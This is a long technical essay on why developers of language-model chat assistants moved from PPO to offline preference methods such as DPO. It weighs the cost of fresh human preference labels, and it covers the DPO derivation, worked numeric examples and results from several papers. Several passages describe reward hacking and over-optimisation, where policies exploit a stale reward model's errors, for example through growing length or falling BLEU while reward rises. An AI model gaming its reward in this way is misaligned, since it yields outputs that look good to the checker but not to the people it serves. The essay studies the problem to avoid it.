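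Zhu and Kang's ratio probably exaggerates the difference. It compares the labelling companies' revenues from all customers and all kinds of data with the computing costs of only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang also estimate that spending on labelling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but they attribute much of that to one company, Mercor, and don't expect such growth to continue.

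Several of the largest figures come from people with a financial interest in the industry. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and itself forecast $2 billion for 2025. The venture investor Garg writes in *Meta’s bet on Scale & the new AI data paradigm* that Meta paid nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale in 2025. The deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta's new AI laboratory, so the price doesn't measure what labels cost. Garg also writes that each leading AI company spends about $1 billion a year on human-driven data. Investors in AI companies benefit when the market for data looks large, so this figure needs independent support.

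Human data now includes more than comparisons between two answers. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks became the centre of post-training in 2025. Laboratories pay people to write difficult problems and answers for this training. Zhu and Kang assume $100 for one such item, about 18 times Lambert's estimate for a Llama 2 comparison. We therefore can't tell from the $1 billion figure how much companies spend on keeping reward models current.

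Reinforcement learning has also become much more expensive. Interconnects estimated in 2025 that post-training could account for 40% or more of the total compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In much of this training, a program checks whether the answer is correct, so developers can spend more on computing without spending more on preference labels.

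## What reasons did people give in 2023 for leaving PPO for offline methods?

Researchers who proposed replacements for PPO in 2023 mostly complained that the algorithm itself was unstable, hard to tune and memory-intensive. Of the six papers that introduced well-known alternatives between April 2023 and February 2024, only two mention the cost of collecting preference labels, and one of those makes the same complaint about DPO. None of the six teams reports buying preference labels for training, so their papers are better evidence of PPO's problems than of the cost of keeping a reward model current.

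### How DPO works

DPO became the best known of the alternatives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as PPO, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any given reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximises this objective:

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

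Z(x) is the normaliser. It is the sum of reference(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(policy ‖ best policy).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the policy equals the best one.

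Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^(reward/β) | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 18% |
| B | 30% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 29% |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 1.48 | 53% |

Here Z is 0.50 + 0.82 + 1.48, or about 2.79. A real language model has too many possible answers to add up all their terms, so developers can't use the formula directly. PPO instead approaches the best policy in small steps, using sampled answers.

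Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula around and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [best policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

For answer C, the first term is 0.1 × log(0.53/0.20), or about 0.097, and the second is 0.1 × log 2.79, or about 0.103. They add up to the reward of 0.2.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and developers never have to calculate it. Putting what remains into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

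−log sigmoid(β log [policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β log [policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

In effect, developers train a reward model that scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Fitting this implicit reward to the labels also trains the corresponding policy.

This example uses one labelled pair, again with β at 0.1. The reference model is about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The table shows the same pair after some training.

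| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −36 | −44 |
| Change | +4 | −6 |
| Implicit reward | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The gap in implicit reward is now 1.0, which gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31. The policy is about 3,000 times as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one.

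Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weighting concentrates training on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The weight has fallen from 0.50 at the start to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

### What DPO removes

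DPO doesn't require sampling during training, because it only calculates the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. It uses only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference. It drops the separate reward model, and it drops the value model because there are no advantages to estimate.

DPO also still needs preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that begins with sampling pairs of answers from the reference model and asking people to compare them. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead. If the model that generated a dataset's answers isn't available, they first fine-tune their own reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the policy. This helps only at the start of training, and DPO doesn't supply labels for the answers the policy gives later.

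### Six alternatives to PPO

The other five teams replaced PPO in different ways:

- **RRHF.** Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, gather several answers to each prompt from any mix of models and people. They rank the answers by reward and train the policy to make the higher-ranked ones more probable.
- **RAFT.** Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, use rejection sampling in repeated rounds, each time sampling from the newest policy.
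- **SLiC-HF.** Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, train the policy until the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the other by a set margin. A second term in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point.
- **ReST.** Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, sample a large batch of answers and fine-tune on those that score above a threshold. They raise the threshold several times before sampling again.
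- **KTO.** Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers marked good or bad, so they don't need pairs.

RAFT and ReST sample new answers from the current policy during training, so they are not fully offline. The table lists each team's reasons for its method and whether the method still uses a separate reward model.

| Method | Instability or tuning | Memory or computing | Cost of new labels | Separate reward model |
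|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, by Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| RAFT, by Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| SLiC-HF, by Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept in one of two versions |
| DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped |
| ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| KTO, by Ethayarajh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |

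The 2023 complaints about PPO concerned memory, code and sampling time. Yuan and colleagues' alternative kept one or two models in memory instead of four, and added about 30 lines of code to an ordinary fine-tuning script. Sampling answers beforehand took them four to six hours on eight GPUs, and training took another four to six. When they sampled during training instead, it took about 30 hours. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed SLiC-HF, explain that sampling is slow in PPO because the policy keeps changing. OpenAI's summarisation project updated it after every 512 answers, so each batch had to wait for the one before it. SLiC-HF samples every answer from a fixed model, so a developer can generate them all in parallel.

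University groups with small computing budgets might be able to train a 7-billion-parameter policy only by loading one model at a time, as RAFT does.

Two teams in the table mention labels, but for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues wanted to reuse labels collected for another model, while Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted labels that were cheaper to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe RLHF as slow and unstable, but in their introduction they complain instead about the cost of preference data.

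The design of these methods also suggests that avoiding reward model retraining was not the main reason for leaving PPO. RRHF, RAFT, ReST and the more stable version of SLiC-HF all use a frozen reward model. In RAFT, Dong and colleagues keep sampling and fine-tuning against the same reward model until the reward stops rising. A developer who adopts one of these methods gets rid of PPO but still has a reward model that goes stale.

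Gulcehre and colleagues list reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, among the drawbacks of online methods such as PPO. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers using RAFT can limit it by inspecting the selected answers. Neither team's introduction connects reward hacking with the cost of fresh labels. Later writers give similar reasons for the move to offline methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

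These statements are limited evidence, because researchers presenting a new algorithm tend to stress what it changes. All six teams also trained on existing data or with an existing reward model, and if they paid people at all, it was only to judge the results. Even if recurring labels were a heavy expense for companies, these papers might not have mentioned it.

### Reusing labels from another model

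SLiC-HF comes closest to claiming a reduced need for labelling. Zhao and colleagues list among their contributions that their method makes it "unnecessary to collect costly new feedback data" for a new model. They trained a 770-million-parameter summarisation policy on about 64,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project, all between summaries written by other models.

The researchers tried two versions. In the direct version, they trained on OpenAI's pairs unchanged. The model's summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length, and the researchers suspect this was because the pairs came from other models. In the other version, their own fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on OpenAI's comparisons chose the better ones. This version converged reliably.

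| Version | Average length | Share preferred to human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24 words | 45% |
| Direct, best checkpoint | 41 words | 83% |
| Own summaries, ranked | 38 words | 86% |

The ranking model that produced these percentages also chose the training pairs for the second version, which biases the comparison in that version's favour. Human judges preferred the second version to OpenAI's much larger PPO policy 66% of the time. However, the second version's summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two policies did about equally well.

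The old labels were useful for a new model, but training directly on them was less stable. The fix was to sample answers from the new model and score them with a frozen ranking model, which could go stale if training went on long enough.

PPO can reuse old labels in the same way, so a developer in 2023 didn't have to give it up to use labels collected on another model's outputs. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with PPO and DPO on the same OpenAI comparisons, starting from a model that hadn't written the summaries being compared. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO policy's summaries beat human-written ones 57% of the time, and the DPO policy's 61%.

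### KTO and the price of a pair

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe preference pairs as relatively scarce and expensive to collect. In an earlier version of their abstract, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces, they gave this as a main reason for using KTO. They write that judgements of single answers as good or bad are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect, and would help developers "rapidly iterate on models".

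This argument depends on developers continuing to collect feedback. A developer who planned to train once on a fixed dataset would gain little from faster collection. KTO could therefore make upkeep cheaper, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the need for it.

The argument also gives no reason to move from PPO to DPO, because DPO needs pairs too. The abstract of NVIDIA's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment With KTO*, a conference talk by the chief technology officer of the AI company Contextual AI, criticises both RLHF and DPO because paired labels are expensive and slow to obtain. Contextual AI, where some of KTO's authors worked, gave both kinds of reason when it announced the method, writing that RLHF has many moving parts, which open-source developers had struggled to get working, and that human preference labelling quickly becomes very expensive.

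The experiments support the claim that pairs are unnecessary. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly made their good and bad labels by splitting existing preference pairs. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, and KTO still beat DPO. They didn't measure how much a developer would save by collecting single judgements from scratch.

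### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

The chat model Zephyr-7B showed many open-source developers that DPO worked. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hugging Face built it from Mistral 7B. The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, which would cost $64 to $128 at $2 per GPU-hour.

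Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built this dataset, *UltraFeedback*, because they considered data the "first and primary issue" holding back feedback learning in open-source models. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs, compared with a total of about 266,000 in the five earlier public, human-labelled preference datasets they list.

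For each instruction, Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. Mistral 7B was not among the 17 models, so none of the labels covered the policy's own answers, even at the start.

Tunstall and colleagues mention both kinds of saving, writing that their method for training Zephyr requires no human annotation and no sampling during training. They also write that companies often collect human feedback at enormous cost, and give Llama 2-Chat as an example. Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's authors, had estimated the price of Llama 2's labels three months earlier, so the team had a good idea of the cost it was avoiding.

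However, the two savings came from separate decisions. Using DPO removed the need for sampling, and using GPT-4 labels removed the need for human annotators. Other developers combined AI labels with PPO. Xwin-LM, which Tunstall and colleagues compare with Zephyr, was trained with PPO on preferences from other models. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on their dataset, and both best-of-n sampling and PPO against that reward model improved their chat model.

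| Model | Training on preferences | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM 7B | PPO, AI labels | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO, AI labels | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | RLHF, human labels | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Xwin-LM 70B | PPO, AI labels | not reported | 95.6% |

MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr did better than the 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM on both, but the difference could come largely from the starting model rather than from DPO, since Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's training data and scored the MT-Bench answers, which may have favoured Zephyr over Llama 2-Chat.

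Zephyr's results gave other developers a reason to try the cheap combination of free labels and DPO, regardless of which contributed more. This combination is consistent with at least three explanations for the move to offline methods: developers wanted to escape PPO, they wanted to stop paying for fresh labels, or free datasets had made buying labels unnecessary with any algorithm.

### Relief from PPO

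If PPO itself was the problem, developers should have preferred DPO even when both used the same labels or when the reward could not go stale. Rafailov and colleagues tested the second case by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with an existing sentiment classifier defining quality. In one version, PPO received the classifier's scores directly as its reward, so no reward model could go stale. DPO learned only from pairs that the classifier had ranked, yet it reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence.

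This result depends on how well the researchers had tuned PPO, and the task is very simple. But the difficulty of tuning PPO was one of the reasons people gave for leaving it. Rafailov and colleagues also tested a publicly available PPO model trained on Anthropic's data, and couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting at which it beat the base model. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so they didn't run it and instead compared their policy with summaries that OpenAI had already released.

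Ethayarajh and colleagues removed sampling and the reward model from PPO. Their offline variant trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, gives every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and keeps PPO's usual limit on how much a probability can change. It performed as well as DPO on six of the seven models they tried but fell well behind on the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. It was still sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable, though less so than ordinary RLHF.

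So even a version of PPO that never needs new labels was awkward to use. The researchers acknowledge that this variant differs from standard PPO in several ways, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from sampling and how much from the loss.

### Relief from recurring labels

A developer who wanted to stop buying labels in 2023 could have done so and kept using PPO. PPO also works on a fixed dataset, as Cui and colleagues showed with UltraFeedback and OpenAI had largely shown with InstructGPT. Neither PPO nor DPO needs new labels in that case, so switching between them saves nothing on labelling.

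PPO against a frozen reward model eventually over-optimises, so a developer who wanted the best results from it had to keep collecting labels. DPO has no separate reward model to maintain, so it may have looked like a way to avoid this upkeep.

ReST provides some of the best evidence for this reply. Gulcehre and colleagues tested it on machine translation, using an existing reward model called Metric X to score the translations. On German-to-English translation, PPO raised the average reward from 70.9 to 71.6, but its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, a possible sign of reward hacking. With a similar number of samples, ReST reached a reward of 77.8 with no drop in BLEU.

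ReST had trouble with its frozen reward model too. A second round of sampling raised the reward further, but human ratings were highest after one round. Gulcehre and colleagues found that reward models generalise worse as the policy moves away from the model that produced the original data. They considered it essential to address this problem when training needs several rounds. They suggested retraining the reward model between rounds on human labels for the latest policy's answers, but left this for future work.

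Other researchers were also trying to keep old labels useful for longer. *MetaRM* (2024) proposes training the reward model on the original pairs while also pushing it to give clearly different scores to the new policy's answers. This needs no new labels, although the scores can be clearly different and still rank the answers in the wrong order.

How well the reply holds depends on how far a developer wants to train. As a rough guide, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs, with a/b at 3 as before, peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. A developer who stops at 18, where OpenAI's summarisation policy ended, gets 89% of the peak improvement without new labels. Relabelling once, halfway along the distance to the peak, would raise the improvement at the peak's distance by 69%, provided the curve keeps the same shape in the second round. PPO is therefore usable without upkeep, but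 it gives up a good deal of quality.

This makes the labelling explanation more plausible for companies competing to have the best assistant than for groups that wanted a decent one cheaply. But published reasons are hardest to find for the companies that had the most to gain from ending upkeep. Meta also kept buying labels for Llama 2-Chat through several rounds without PPO.

The explanation also assumes that developers believed offline methods would not need upkeep. They had some reason to believe this in 2023. Gulcehre and colleagues describe offline methods as less prone to reward hacking, though they add that the quality of the policy depends on the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues were more cautious. They describe the KL penalty, which DPO inherits, as a way to keep the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. But they noticed a slight fall in performance late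 in one training run and asked whether it was over-optimisation.

### Free preference data

Public datasets helped the move to offline methods, because groups that couldn't afford labels would otherwise have had nothing to train on. RRHF, RAFT and DPO all used Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data, and SLiC-HF and DPO used OpenAI's summarisation data. UltraFeedback, which came later, was larger and more varied, and covered general chat.

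Cui and colleagues' remark about data being the primary obstacle suggests that the cost of a first set of labels, which is separate from upkeep, had kept many open-source developers out of RLHF. A group that has never bought labels has no recurring cost to avoid, and a free dataset solves its problem whether it then uses PPO or DPO.

Free data can't by itself explain why so many of these groups chose DPO, because PPO could use the same data. Xwin-LM's developers, for example, had AI preference labels and used PPO. Once both algorithms could start from the same free pairs, developers only had to compare memory, sampling and tuning, and DPO was easier on all three.

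## Does training without a separate reward model remove the need for fresh labels?

Developers who want to keep improving the same policy still need fresh labels. DPO learns from preference pairs much as a reward model does, and it can over-optimise when the pairs never change. Policies usually improve when developers replace old pairs with new ones made from the policy's own answers. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO instead of PPO, yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. However, some open-source developers have had good results from a single round of DPO on pairs written entirely by other models.

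### Why DPO can over-optimise

DPO's implicit reward can become outdated even though it changes with every update to the policy, because all of those changes come from the same labelled pairs. If the policy starts producing answers unlike the ones in the pairs, the data doesn't show whether those answers are good.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. In the earlier example, training raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, which gave a loss of 0.31. The loss would have been the same if training had lowered the chosen answer by 1 and the rejected one by 11. The policy would then write both answers less often, and unlabelled answers would become more probable.

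In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers in their datasets became less probable during training, especially in offline runs.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and never C. The only label is that A is better than B. Any policy that sometimes writes A and never writes B minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

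Real language models give every answer some probability, so the contrast is less stark. Even so, PPO applies the KL penalty to answers sampled from the current policy, whereas DPO never samples any. Xu and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, any policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach any policy that PPO would reach by exploiting the reward model's errors, as well as others that PPO would avoid.

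### How soon quality falls

Rafailov, one of DPO's inventors, and his co-authors measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, SLiC and IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. They tried each method with seven strengths of KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

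As with PPO, quality rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the largest model peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the exact shape is uncertain.

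Penalising long summaries didn't prevent over-optimisation. The researchers also couldn't detect it from how accurately the implicit reward ranked labelled pairs, because under DPO and SLiC this accuracy had little or no relationship with the quality of the policy's summaries. A developer could stop training early or use a stronger KL penalty, but would then miss any improvement that further training on better data might bring. All the runs used fixed pairs, so they don't show how much new labels would have helped.

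### New answers and new labels

Developers who use DPO can update their data with iterative DPO, in which they repeatedly sample answers from the latest policy, rank them, and train on the resulting pairs. This gives them new labels if people rank the answers, but only new answers if a frozen reward model does the ranking.

Tang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mostly tested new answers ranked by a frozen model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tested new labels, though none came from human labellers.

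| | Labels collected once | New labels on newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | InstructGPT, for the most part; PPO runs by Xu and colleagues | Anthropic's weekly rounds; the last version of Llama 2-Chat |
| DPO or a similar loss | **Old answers:** Zephyr. **New answers, frozen judge:** Tang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | Llama 3; Xiong and colleagues; Guo and colleagues |

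None of these studies tested all four combinations with the same models and data. In particular, none compared PPO and DPO when both had equally fresh human labels.

### New answers ranked by a frozen model

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss and the same original labels, which came from an 11-billion-parameter model instead of people. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to rank the policy's new answers throughout training.

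The researchers tested summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. They tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policy but used one configuration for the online policy, so more careful tuning doesn't explain the online policy's advantage.

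They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied answers | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| Online training sees better answers | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | The policy improved only slightly |
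| The preference model ranks pairs more accurately than the offline policy | Compare the offline policies' ranking accuracy with the quality of their answers | Little correlation |
| The loss works poorly offline because it compares two answers | Fine-tune only on the preferred answer in each pair | The gap remained, except on general chat |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

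These tests weaken the explanations but don't rule them out. When the researchers fine-tuned only on preferred answers, for instance, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. The variety of the answers may therefore matter more with some losses than others.

Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the policy's starting model. Pairs generated by a much-improved policy were less useful, even though their answers were better. A dataset's usefulness can therefore depend on which policy is being trained.

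Shuffling the online pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them more eventually made the policy much worse. This supports collecting data in rounds, since a developer can apparently tolerate some delay between sampling an answer and training on it.

The preference model went stale even though training used new answers. Its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the policy eventually over-optimised. Online training still achieved more with the old labels before quality fell.

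*RLHF Workflow* (Dong et al.) applied the same idea to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The researchers used a frozen reward model to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt, then trained on these pairs with DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
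| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Arena-Hard works much like AlpacaEval, and this version of AlpacaEval corrects for response length. The improvement required no new labels. The comparison is less controlled than Tang's, because the reward model was trained on a broad collection of public datasets and may have added information that the offline pairs did not contain.

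Dong and colleagues trained with the DPO loss, which doesn't need a separate reward model. They still trained one to supply the preference pairs, because open-source groups usually can't afford to have people label new answers.

### How much do new labels add?

Xiong and colleagues come closest to separating the value of new answers from that of new labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on helpfulness conversations, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. One policy trained offline on 77,000 labelled pairs. Another started with 25,000 pairs and received 52,000 more over three rounds, all labelled by the reward model, for the same total.

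They also tested two methods that trained a reward model on only the original labels and used it to rank new answers. RSO samples answers that the reward model scores highly and trains on them with DPO. Multi-step RSO does this in stages, so each stage can sample from a better policy.

| Method | Labels | Answers used for training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 at the start | Old | 2.15 |
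| RSO | 77,000 at the start | New, in one stage | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 at the start | New, in several stages | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | 25,000 at the start, 52,000 later | Old and new | 2.67 |

Iterative DPO with new labels improved the reward by 0.52 over offline DPO. Multi-step RSO improved it by 0.44, or 85% as much, without any new labels. On prompts from a different dataset, it improved the reward by 93% as much. Most of the benefit in this experiment could therefore have come from training on new answers rather than from new labels.

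The remaining difference is small and may be partly due to length, since the policy with new labels wrote answers about 10% longer. When GPT-4 compared each method with offline DPO on 100 prompts, iterative DPO won 42 and lost 13, while multi-step RSO won 37 and lost 24.

A frozen reward model might do worse over a longer run. Xiong and colleagues therefore consider it a second choice to human judgement, which should remain reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point. Three rounds with a small policy don't show how long the old labels would have remained good enough.

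Guo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from new labels. At every training step, their policy, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 (XS), wrote two answers to each prompt, the largest version (L) chose the better one, and the researchers updated the policy with DPO. They compared the result with offline DPO on existing human labels.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
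|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Human raters made these comparisons. On summarisation, scores from an automatic judge also showed that offline DPO got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

The policies differed in who had labelled their data as well as in how new the labels were. To separate these two factors, Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on feedback from PaLM 2-L, the same model that served as the live judge. This policy and the one trained with the live judge both learned from new answers, but the one with the frozen reward model won less than 30% of comparisons between them.

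That is good evidence against relying on a frozen reward model for a long run, but staleness may not explain the whole difference. The reward model only approximated the larger model's judgements, and may have made errors even on the original answers.

New labels were not always better than old ones. When Guo and colleagues used smaller judges for the summarisation task, online DPO lost its advantage over offline DPO.

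| Judge | Win rate against offline DPO | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% | 87% |

With the smallest judge, human raters gave online DPO an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5, against 3.46 for offline DPO, so old human labels were about as useful as new labels from a weak judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* gives another reason to be careful about such results. It attributes nearly all the gains in popular AI-feedback recipes to using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the fine-tuning examples.

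Having people label samples at every step would be expensive. Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. At Lambert's estimate of $5.64 per comparison, human labels for that many pairs would cost about $1.4 million.

### Does PPO still have an advantage?

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline and iterative DPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored the answers with a separate reward model. Offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Training on new answers therefore closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, even though a frozen reward model ranked those answers.

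With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 36% of comparisons, iterative DPO won 28%, and the rest were ties. On this task, much of PPO's advantage over offline DPO seems to have come from training on the policy's own answers.

On a safety dataset, offline DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time when the starting model had not trained on that dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 72%, and two rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.7%. But removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised offline DPO's rate to 96%, so conflicting or unhelpful labels had caused much of the problem. Iterative DPO also remained far less helpful than PPO.

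On programming problems, training on new answers did not bring DPO's performance close to PPO's. The researchers used tests to check whether each program worked, so there was no learned reward model to go stale. The table shows how often a 34-billion-parameter model solved problems from the APPS benchmark when it could submit five programs per problem.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
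|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning or DPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO, improved version | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The improved version of PPO normalised the advantages, used larger batches and gradually updated the reference model. Without these changes, PPO made the policy much worse. Developers who saw a result like that in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that PPO was not worth the trouble.

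This was probably a weak test of iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model and, when none worked, used a correct solution from the dataset. Many of the preferred programs may therefore have been unlike anything the policy would write. Still, accurate labels were not enough to make DPO work well here.

### Llama 3 dropped PPO but kept buying labels

Llama 3 is the clearest industrial example of training with DPO while regularly collecting new labels. In each of six rounds, Meta collected preference labels and trained a reward model, which it used to select answers by rejection sampling. It then fine-tuned the policy on those answers and trained it with DPO. Each later round started with new labels on answers from the latest models.

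Annotators compared answers from two models, which Meta had sometimes trained on different data or for different strengths, such as programming. They could also edit the better answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers instead of two. As the policy improved, Meta asked for more complex prompts in areas where the policy still did badly.

Meta trained the reward model on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO, leaving out pairs with similar answers in both cases. The different treatment of old data suggests that Meta considered current answers more important for DPO than for the reward model. This fits earlier findings. Tang found that DPO-like training works best on answers close to the policy's own, and Wolf and colleagues found that reward models do best when trained on all the labels so far.

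If that is right, DPO could make upkeep more expensive in one respect. Suppose a developer buys six equal batches of labels and uses only the newest batch for DPO. In the last round, the reward model can learn from all six batches, but DPO from only one. The old labels still help indirectly, because the reward model trained on them selects answers for fine-tuning.

Meta tried PPO but, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better. Xu and colleagues got better results from PPO, but Meta's DPO runs had new human labels in every round and theirs did not. Fresh labels may have removed much of the disadvantage DPO has with fixed data.

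Meta's decision to leave PPO is strong evidence that a developer could have good reasons to do so without expecting to save on labels. Meta went from five policy versions for Llama 2-Chat to six rounds for Llama 3, and Lambert's outside estimate of its spending on preference data also rose. If Meta had mainly wanted to end upkeep, it would have stopped collecting new preferences or collected them less often.

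Meta's choice is weaker evidence about how much it disliked the cost of upkeep. Meta could afford both new labels and PPO, so we can infer little from its choice about groups that could afford neither. Meta also bought labels for reasons other than preventing staleness, since it was adding abilities, writing harder prompts and comparing its models. Without a run that repeated the six rounds on the first round's labels, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the data current.

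### When pairs from other models are enough

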